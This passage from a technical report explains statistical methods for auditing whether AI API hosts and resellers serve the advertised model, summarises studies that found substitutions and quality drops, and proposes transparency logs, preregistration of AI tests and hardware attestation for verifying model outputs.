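The p-value of 0.001 becomes 318.3, and the others become 0.32, 0, −0.32 and −0.73. Their average, *T*, is 63.5, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.005. The tester would raise an alarm at both the 5% and 1% levels.

A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.44, hiding the one question that separated the endpoints. The Cauchy formula lets a single strong result dominate, which is useful because two models may favor different numbers but the same colors. It also works approximately when the p-values are related, as they might be if the same overloaded server answered all five questions.

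The formula is less good at combining weak evidence. Five p-values of 0.06 combine to 0.06, which raises no alarm at the 5% level. Fisher's older method, which assumes that the results are independent, would combine them to about 0.002. A p-value close to 1 can also cancel strong evidence, since the formula converts 0.999 to −318.3. In the published procedure, a question that gets the same answer every time from both endpoints has a p-value of exactly 1, which the formula turns into negative infinity. Unless the software handles this case separately, one such question would prevent any alarm, so testers should leave such questions out.

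Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, substituting each for every other, and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 resulting pairs. They report detailed results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash. With 50 answers per question, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for all four. With ten answers per question, it was right 91.5% of the time for GLM-5.3.

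These averages are a poor measure of false alarms. For each claimed model, 15 of the 16 endpoints tested were substitutes and one was genuine. Even if the genuine endpoint had set off an alarm 5% of the time, the average could still have been above 99.5%.

One audit cost from $0.003 for DeepSeek Flash to $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Collecting the fingerprint, which the tester can reuse, cost from $0.06 to $0.96.

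After an alarm, the tester can compare the reseller's answers with the fingerprints of other models to find the best match. In simulations, five answers per question identified the right substitute 98% of the time. If the reseller swaps only some requests, the same comparison can estimate the share. Suppose 7 makes up 70% of the advertised model's answers and 20% of the substitute's. If 50% of the reseller's answers are 7, the reseller is probably sending 40% of requests to the substitute. In simulations with half the requests swapped and 50 answers per question, the typical error was about 6 percentage points. All these simulations included the true substitute among the candidates, which a tester cannot count on with a real reseller.

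The four methods need different access and suit different jobs:

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and answers from a reference | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 | Caught a median of 77.4% of alterations |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities, and earlier samples | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.915 |
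| B3IT | Text, and earlier samples | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.9 |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | Text, and answers from a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct for four models |

The last row looks best partly because its tests swapped one whole model for another, which is much easier to detect than a single training step. Running that kind of audit hourly would also cost $26 to $420 a year. A sensible arrangement is to run one of the cheap single-token checks all the time and pay for a fuller comparison when that check raises an alarm.

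### What testers have found at hosts

Anyone may download an open model and sell access to it, so the same Llama or DeepSeek model is often available from a dozen companies. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed both from Meta's published weights at full precision and from the same weights at a common, slightly lower precision. They flagged 11 of the 31: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

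Quantization, a watermark or faulty software could also cause a failure, so a failure does not mean that the host served a different model. Customers had little chance of knowing, because only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that could affect the answers. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and none of its endpoints failed. The paper discloses this connection and says Together learned of the results only when they became public.

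Repeated monitoring has found changes at many hosts. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities at 189 endpoints for over four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but smaller updates may have occurred there.

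The researchers asked some of the hosts about the earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

The B3IT study had more success confirming the changes it detected. It checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was a Mistral model at Together AI, whose public changelog showed that the company had redirected the name to a different, larger Mistral model on January 29, 2026. Changes to a DeepSeek model at two other hosts may have had a similar cause.

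*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared hosts with each other by putting questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" to 165 models on OpenRouter, in four languages, for a total of $34.44. In 10 of 34 cases where two hosts offered the same model, their answers differed as much as those of different models. With the test's threshold set so that false alarms and missed swaps were equally common, the rate of each was 7.3%. False alarms at about that rate would account for two or three of the ten cases, and different serving software could explain some of the others. One endpoint sold as a company's own flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

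### What testers have found at resellers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so a reseller has to forward each request to the developer or another intermediary. Some resellers serve countries that the developers do not, and others offer lower prices.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers of AI model access that did not disclose where they got their answers. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The study tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a set of specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the advertised model. In tests on endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model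 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time.

At that error rate, chance would produce about one false match in 24, so most of the 11 endpoints probably did behave differently from the official ones. It is less clear which models they were running. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. A model that small should have done far worse. In two other cases, the closest match was a more expensive model than the advertised one, and a reseller has no reason to make that swap. LLMmap always picks the closest match from a list, so it may have given the wrong name to a model that was not on the list or to an altered copy of the advertised one.

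The worst loss of quality occurred in three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored about 37% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, while the official version scored 83.82%. LLMmap fingerprinted all three as the right model, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but reduced how long it could reason, to save money.

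Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They compared accuracy on 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, chosen because the official model usually got them right and cheaper ones often did not. Their method builds on *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by their answers about facts at the edge of their knowledge, including their consistent mistakes.

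Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price had significantly different accuracy on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. The largest gap was for a cheap version of Claude Opus 5 that answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official version got all of them right. The link with price is uncertain, because a difference that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more does not reliably protect buyers.

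The results also changed over time. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two failed only the second. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official accuracy in the first round but was 25 percentage points lower in the second. It sometimes wrote that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. That would make sense if some requests were going to an older model.

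Passing this test does not rule out substitution either. The researchers simulated a reseller that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5, the test detected it every time.

Some resellers may have changed the prompt instead of the model. For one question that the official service counted as 36 input tokens, three resellers reported more than 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or inflated token counts would explain the difference. At the one reseller where the researchers could check both the token counts and the account balance, customers paid for the extra tokens.

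### What an alarm means

A hidden prompt can set off an alarm even when the provider is serving the correct weights. Miao and colleagues measured this by changing models' settings without changing their weights. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format caused an alarm at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, causing an alarm in at most 31% of audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, a version of Claude Opus 5 went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing questions.

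An alarm is still useful in these cases, because a customer who paid for an unmodified model has not received one, and a researcher cannot attribute the results to the official version. But the alarm alone is not enough evidence to accuse the reseller of swapping the model. Repeating the test with several system prompts helps, and so does asking the provider what changed, if the provider answers.

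An alarm also does not show that anyone is worse off. Log-probability tracking can detect the effect of a single training step, which few customers would notice, and a large change may be an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming problems, and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in score differences.

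False alarms add up when someone monitors many endpoints. A test at the 5% level on 100 unchanged endpoints produces about five false alarms a day:

$$100\times0.05=5$$

Real changes are much rarer than false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every four days across 100 endpoints. Even if the test caught all of them, only about one alarm in 22 would be real.

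Retesting the flagged endpoints with fresh answers would reduce false alarms to 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a day, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real. The reduction is smaller if both tests use the same stored reference, because any chance error in the reference affects both.

The monitor could also use a stricter level of 0.05% instead of 5%, which would produce one false alarm every 20 days. Miao and colleagues' method can barely reach that level with evidence from a single question. It treats any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001, and one such result among five gives a combined p-value of about 0.0005, or 0.05%. Chauvin and colleagues used stricter rules in their monitoring studies. For log-probabilities, they required *S* to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For B3IT, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which excludes brief faults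 as well as chance variation.

A provider could also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, so a pass applies only to the queries in the test. Stronger assurance would require evidence from the provider's hardware or a cryptographic proof.

All four methods also need a reference. For an open model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the published weights and collect one at any time. For a closed model, the reference has to come from the developer's own service, which may have changed since the developer published its safety results. Once the developer removes the old version, nobody outside the company can collect its answers. With Miao and colleagues' method, a fingerprint costs less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced, so a researcher can collect one on the day of an experiment and publish it with the results.

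## Public logs and advance registration: making changes and omissions visible

A researcher who saves a model's fingerprint on the day of an experiment can compare it with the model's answers a year later. Other people have less reason to trust the fingerprint, because the researcher could have edited the file since. The same doubt applies to old I/B/E/S downloads and daily copies of a leaderboard.

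Web security engineers addressed this problem for website certificates by building public logs in which readers can detect any later change. AI developers and testers could record their results the same way. The log would still omit results that nobody entered, so they would also need to adopt medicine's rule of registering each test before anyone knows the result.

### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to google.com, the site's server sends it a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to google.com. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so a single careless or compromised authority can endanger every website.

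In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for other people's domains. On August 28, someone used a false certificate for google.com to intercept connections from users in Iran. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least July 19. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but DigiNotar had not kept records of them all, so nobody may ever know the full number. The company went bankrupt that September.

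Google opened the first public certificate log in March 2013, according to the timeline on the Certificate Transparency project's website. The technical specification *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the design. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log's server returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome and Safari reject certificates with fewer than two of these promises, according to the project's step-by-step guide. Anyone can read the logs, so Google can search them for google.com certificates that it never requested.

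The system has helped people find false certificates, although it cannot stop an authority from issuing them. In September 2026, attackers took over the registries for web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and used them to get certificates for several Google domains. *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google then found other victims in the logs, including large global brands, and blocked those certificates in Chrome too. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* describes a count by the news site iTnews, which compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. Nobody has independently reproduced that count, though anyone could try because the logs are public.

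In October 2026, the logs also provided evidence that a security flaw had not been used against Chrome users. A researcher discovered that eight private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra had been so weak since April 2025 that anyone could work them out. An attacker could have used them to issue false certificates without breaking into anything. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) reports Chrome's statement that no website certificate from these sources had ever appeared in the logs. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates by default, so its users were safe. Many other programs, including common tools for downloading software, do not check the logs, so their users do not have the same assurance.

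Logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said it had been testing its systems. All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them publicly until September 2025. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have noticed. It sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, but its own alerts did not cover numerical addresses, and there were too many certificates for staff to review by hand.

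The logs have also become expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the cloud costs of one operator, Let's Encrypt, at close to a million dollars a year. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total during 2013. Some operators also broke their promise to add new certificates within a fixed time, normally 24 hours. Let's Encrypt has since moved to a cheaper design that stores the log as ordinary files and adds each certificate before issuing that promise. According to the newsletter Feisty Duck, five organizations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates.

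### Hashes

The logs depend on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files of any length. The most common method, SHA-256, always gives 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

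If Thomson had printed a hash of the I/B/E/S database in a newspaper in 2002, anyone with a 2002 download could have proved in 2007 that the file was authentic. But with one hash for the whole database, a reader needs the complete file to check a single recommendation, and can't tell from a changed hash whether Thomson added a new recommendation or someone altered an old one. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, avoids both problems.

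### A Merkle tree of eight entries

Suppose a log contains eight test results. The operator hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and $\|$ means placing one value after the other. The operator repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left, the root:

```
                        root
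                 /                \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h1    h2  h3    h4       h5    h6  h7    h8
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of entries. If someone later edits entry 3, then $h_3$, $h_{34}$, $h_{1234}$ and the root all change.

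A reader who has entry 3 and the signed root can check that the entry is in the log without seeing the others. The operator supplies three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The reader hashes entry 3 to get $h_3$ and then works upward:

$$h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad h_{1234}=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{1234}\,\|\,h_{5678})$$

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake this inclusion proof for a different entry, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. In Laurie and colleagues' specification, the software puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

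Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For *n* entries, the proof needs at most

$$\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A million entries need 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. That is 640 bytes, about as much text as a short paragraph. A log of two billion certificates needs 31.

The reader also wants to know that nobody has rewritten the log since last month. Suppose the reader saved the root when there were only six entries. That root was

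$$R_6=H(h_{1234}\,\|\,h_{56}).$$

The operator now supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The reader combines $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$ and checks that the result equals the saved $R_6$. The reader then calculates

$$R_8=H\big(h_{1234}\,\|\,H(h_{56}\,\|\,h_{78})\big)$$

and checks it against the current root. If both match, the log of eight entries begins with the same six entries as before, in the same order. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, no value of $h_{1234}$ would fit both roots. This is a consistency proof, and for a million entries it needs at most 21 hashes.

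If I/B/E/S had kept a log like this, a subscriber who saved a single root from August 2001 could have detected that the record changed when 1,716 recommendations disappeared that September. The failed check would not have shown which entries were missing, so someone would still have needed an old copy to identify them.

The operator can still correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, which keeps the log an as-was record.

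### Two histories and independent witnesses

Both kinds of proof are checked against a root, so a dishonest operator could keep two trees and give different readers different roots. For example, entry 5 could be a failed safety test in the tree shown to a regulator and a pass in the one shown to customers. Each tree would have valid inclusion proofs and grow consistently, so neither the regulator nor the customers would notice the discrepancy.

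The regulator and the customers could discover the deception by comparing their roots. If both roots cover eight entries but differ, the operator's signatures on them prove misconduct. If one tree is larger, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator cannot provide.

Most readers will never compare roots, so independent organizations called witnesses can do it for them. A witness keeps the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before it signs a new one. Readers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

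Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require two signatures. The operator could show one tree to two of the witnesses and a different tree to another two, and all four would sign in good faith. Readers therefore have to require signatures from more than half of them. If readers require *t* signatures out of *n*, any two conflicting roots must have at least

$$2t-n$$

signers in common, and each of those signers must have broken the rules. With four signatures out of five, an operator would need three dishonest witnesses.

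Google is building outside signatures into a new kind of website certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes certificates that consist mainly of a proof of inclusion in a tree, so an authority cannot issue one without logging it. Google plans to begin issuing them publicly with established log operators in early 2027 and to admit more authorities later that year. Google's trial-phase rules, in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, already include "mirroring cosigners", which keep copies of a log and sign its roots.

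Deciding how many outside signatures Chrome should require is harder. A presentation by a Chrome engineer on transparency.dev lists options that range from two independent mirrors to Google's signature alone. Requiring only Google's signature would make certificates smallest, but everyone would have to trust Google to notice a second tree.

### A log entry for an AI test

A log of AI tests could use the same trees and witnesses. The developer or outside tester would submit entries, and other organizations would run the log. Suppose a company gives its model 500 questions and the model answers 412 correctly. The entry could look like this:

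| Field | Example | Change that readers could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weight files | A new model under an old name, as with Gemini in May 2025 |
| System prompt and settings | Hash of the prompt; temperature 0; high effort | A length limit added to the prompt, as in Claude Code |
| Serving software | Version 4.2.1 | An update that drops part of the conversation |
| Test code | Hash of the questions and grading program | A longer time limit or a stricter rule about capital letters |
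| Raw results | Hash of all 500 answers; 412 correct | Answers removed or graded differently later |
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:00 UTC | A backdated result |
| Signature | The tester's digital signature | An entry made in someone else's name |

The tester's own clock is weak evidence of the date, but the witnesses' signatures show that the entry existed by the time they signed the root.

The tester also has to store the 500 answers and the test code, because a hash can confirm that a file is unchanged but cannot restore a lost one. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of programs that scan AI models for security problems, is a good example of what to keep. Its public files include all 510 individual run records, the scanners' raw output, their version numbers and SHA-256 hashes. A program calculates the published scores from these files, so nobody copies figures by hand.

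A company can publish a hash of a leading model's weights without revealing them, because the only known way to recover the file from its hash is to guess the entire file, which contains billions of weights. The hash still commits the company to those particular weights. An auditor who later gets access to a weight file can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the log. Without access to the weights, the public can still compare hashes to see whether two test results came from identical weights.

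Hashes do not hide short or predictable content so well, because someone can hash every likely value and look for a match. A rival who saw a hash of the test score could do this with each number from 0 to 500. eMudhra's keys were weak for the same reason. Anyone can easily calculate a public key from a private one, but normally can't go backward because there are far too many possible private keys to try. All eight of eMudhra's private keys were numbers below 256, so Helme found them in less than a second by trying every possibility.

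The company can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* to the content *m* before hashing:

$$C=H(r\,\|\,m)$$

Cryptographers call *C* a commitment. The rival can no longer guess *m*, because that would also require guessing *r*. To reveal the score, the company publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can check them against *C*. The company cannot substitute a better score, because it would have to find another pair of values with the same hash.

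A hash shows only whether two sets of weights are identical. One more training step changes the hash completely, and so does storing the same model with fewer digits. The log also doesn't prove that the model it describes is the one answering customers' requests. Proving that requires evidence from the provider's servers.

### Existing tools and proposals

The tools already in use mainly protect models that people download. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, records the signatures in a public log. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a program for signing AI models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the program works with models of any format or size.

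The publisher of a model signs its files with one command. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person who downloads them runs another to check the signature, giving the name of the expected signer. The program compares hashes, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes as a way to confirm that the model is exactly what its creators intended. A publisher could still sign two different files under the same name and give them to different people, but a public log lets others find both signatures.

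In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) thanked contributors to the project from companies including Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. HiddenLayer, which co-leads the project and so has an interest in reporting its adoption, says that NVIDIA's model catalog and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, are adopting the standard. An OpenSSF case study presents Kaggle's use of Sigstore as an example for other sites that host models.

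Signing matters for open models because an attacker could replace a popular model with malware, and attackers have already exploited some weaknesses of this kind (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). Signing does much less for customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, because they never receive a file to check.

Other projects would record more than the finished model. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a Merkle tree of signed records covering each stage of a model's development. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, has a similar aim. *Right to History* (2026) and *NovaFabric* (2026) apply tamper-evident records to the actions of AI agents.

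*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is the closest to the entry above. It describes a hypothetical funding agency that uses a model to assess applications. For each assessment, the agency would log hashes of the application and the output, along with evidence of which model, prompt and scoring guide it had used. The model would stay secret, but an applicant who complained could check that the agency had assessed the right file with the approved prompt, and that nobody had changed the assessment afterward.

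These are research designs, and some are deliberately limited in scope. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests software that issues a receipt for each decision an AI system makes, but describes it as a local mechanism, "not a transparency ecosystem". If a company runs the log and is the only one to check or read it, nobody outside would notice a second version of it. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers such as Chrome reject unlogged ones, but AI has no equivalent check, so a developer can advertise an unlogged benchmark score to anyone. Leaderboards, scientific journals and large customers could change this by refusing unlogged scores.

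### False and missing entries

A Merkle tree protects false entries just as well as true ones. If the tester records 450 correct answers instead of 412, every inclusion and consistency proof will still verify. An auditor with the raw answers could regrade them and find the error, but not if the tester had invented the answers too.

The certificates from the September 2026 hijacks were false entries of this kind. The logs recorded them properly, and Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the company had no reason to think the certificate authorities had done anything wrong. They had checked who controlled each domain, and the attackers were in control at the time. Google still had to work out which of the logged certificates were fraudulent, and warned that it might not have found every affected domain.

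Missing entries are a bigger problem for AI tests than for certificates. A false certificate is useful to an attacker only if a victim's browser sees it, and the browser can require proof that the certificate is in a log. A developer gains nothing by showing anyone a bad test score, so no one gets the chance to check whether it was logged. If a company tests 27 private variants and logs only the best, the log will pass every check because its one entry is genuine.

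### Clinical trials: evidence from a registry

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A drug company that runs several trials may want to publish only the successful ones. A company can also change the question within a single trial. Suppose a useless drug has no effect on any of 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure or days in hospital, and the statistical test for each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one appears to improve or worsen is

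$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

Researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the results and present it as the one they had planned to study can report a finding that is probably just luck. Critics call this outcome switching.

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that the US government launched in 2000, makes both practices easier to detect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that US law requires the organization responsible for a covered trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The organization must also report summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. The registry listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that these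 requirements do not apply to most of them, including early-stage drug trials.

Registration has probably helped, but researchers still leave out results. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* describes a study of 183 trials behind heart and diabetes drugs that US regulators approved between 2005 and 2014:

| | Number of trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 151 | 83% |
| Results posted in the registry | 99 | 54% |
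| Published in a journal | 169 | 92% |

These trials supported drugs that won approval, so their sponsors had less reason to withhold results than the sponsors of failed drugs. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier study which found that 29.5% of trials had not disclosed their results four years after completion. Researchers could calculate that percentage only because the registry also listed trials without reported results.

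Researchers also continue to switch outcomes. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the plans the researchers had recorded beforehand. In 58 of them, the published article left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration had made these changes visible, but the journals' editors had not checked for them before publication. The project wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

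Enforcement has also been weak. According to *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, by 2022 sponsors who had missed their deadlines could have owed more than $5 billion in fines, but the authorities had rarely acted. Some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely, so their results never seemed to be due. Many institutions also lacked relevant policies. An earlier survey, cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, found that only 43% of academic organizations had a policy on registering trials and 35% had one on reporting results.

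### Registering an AI test in advance

An AI developer could use the log to register each test before running it. The registration would contain a hash of the model's weights, the test and its grading rule, the number of runs and a fixed deadline for the results. After the test, the developer would log the results with a reference to the registration. Anyone could list the registrations whose deadlines had passed without a result, even if the developer called the test "ongoing".

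Suppose a developer registers ten variants of a model for the same test and logs only four results, which average 80%. Readers can see that six scores are missing and can calculate limits for the average of all ten, by assuming that the missing scores are all 0% or all 100%:

$$\frac{4\times80+6\times0}{10}=32\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4\times80+6\times100}{10}=92\%$$

The range is wide, but it gives readers a reason not to treat 80% as typical. The developer can narrow it at any time by publishing the missing results.

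A dishonest developer could still run the test privately, look at the score and then register the "planned" test. This is harder in medicine, because a trial needs patients, doctors and months of work. An AI test may take only a few minutes on a private computer. An outside organization could prevent these private runs by keeping the questions secret and running only registered tests. It could also write new questions after registration, so earlier practice runs would not reveal the result.

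Researchers can also register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with researchers who try different models or settings until they get the result they want. The study first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who tried all 11 on just one model would have a 43% chance of at least one false positive.

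On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their full method, including a rule that they would use mid-tier conversational models released after that date by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding small and specialized versions. Six models qualified. The researchers used the first, xAI's Grok 4.20, for the main test and the other five to check whether the result held for later models. They could not have tried these models in advance, and the rule stopped them from picking whichever new one gave the best result. This approach suits outside researchers better than developers, who can test a model long before its release.

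A useful registration also discloses what the researchers already know. For *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the researchers fixed their plan at 14:59 on October 3, 2026, published its hash and recorded the time of every later change. The plan for one experiment stated that three training runs were already complete and that ten more would follow. Readers can therefore give more weight to the ten later runs, whose results nobody had seen when the plan was fixed.

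Advance registration is still voluntary in most AI research. *Reproducibility* (October 2025) found that AI publication venues did not require it and recommended that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests a milder first step, in which conferences and journals ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors had tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reports on AI tests, includes an item on whether a test's developers published a timestamped plan first.

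### Objections: cost and secrecy

The log itself should need little storage. If AI developers worldwide made 10,000 entries a day at 1,000 bytes each, a year's entries would take up 3.65 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Let's Encrypt's old certificate logs needed 7 to 10 terabytes for every six months. Keeping the raw answers would take more space, but testers who want others to be able to check their work need to keep those anyway.

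The time that registration takes is a more serious problem. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that registration could make projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. A developer that tests a model every few hours during training cannot write a plan each time. Software could create the entries automatically, since the computer that starts a test already has the weights, settings and test code.

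Another option is to exempt private experiments but require every advertised score to come from a new, registered run on questions the model has not seen. A fresh run removes the advantage of picking a lucky score, as new votes do on Arena, but readers still would not learn how many variants the company had tried.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A registration could reveal that a new model is nearly finished or being prepared for a particular market. A commitment would hide these details, because the public entry would show only a hash until the company published the contents. The company could agree to do so when it released the model or after a year, whichever came first. Any commitment still closed after that would count as a missing result.

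Rivals could still learn something from the number and timing of a company's entries, so the company could instead register with a trusted outside organization. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, allows for this. It asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit if they also disclose whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with "a credible third party". The outside organization could publish one Merkle root a day for all its clients' registrations. Nobody could then alter a registration unnoticed, and rivals could not tell how many each company had made.

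Some results should stay secret even after a model's release, such as a test that shows in detail how a model helped design a weapon. The company could open the commitment to a regulator or auditor and publish only the overall conclusion. The public would have to trust the regulator's or auditor's account of the details, but would know that the test took place and that someone outside the company had seen the result.

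Missed deadlines also need automatic consequences. US authorities had to pursue each late clinical trial separately and rarely did, while Chrome immediately rejects an unlogged certificate, whoever issued it. A leaderboard could similarly hide a model's score automatically while any of its registered results is overdue.

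## Proving which model produced an answer

Suppose a developer has logged a hash of its model's weights beside a good test score, and outside witnesses have signed the log. A customer's program then asks the model whether a complaint about a late delivery is urgent, and the answer comes back "routine". The log doesn't prove that the tested model gave this answer, because the provider might have sent the complaint to a cheaper model, or to a copy of the tested model whose weights are stored with fewer digits.

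Black-box tests can miss quantized models and partial swaps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their quantized versions. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, model equality testing raised an alarm no more often than expected by chance.

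To do better, the customer needs evidence from inside the provider's system. That evidence can come from the chip that ran the model, a mathematical proof, or an auditor who repeats the calculation.

### Evidence from the chip

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the server's owner normally cannot read or alter. Intel and AMD offer TEEs in their processors, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. With attestation, the complaint would travel like this:

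1. The customer's program asks the server for evidence and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The hardware measured the server's software, by hashing it, when the server started. It now signs this measurement together with the nonce and an encryption key. As Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains, the nonce stops the server from reusing an old report.
3. The program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks up the measurement in a public log.
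4. If everything matches, the program encrypts the complaint with the key it received, so that only the measured server can read it.
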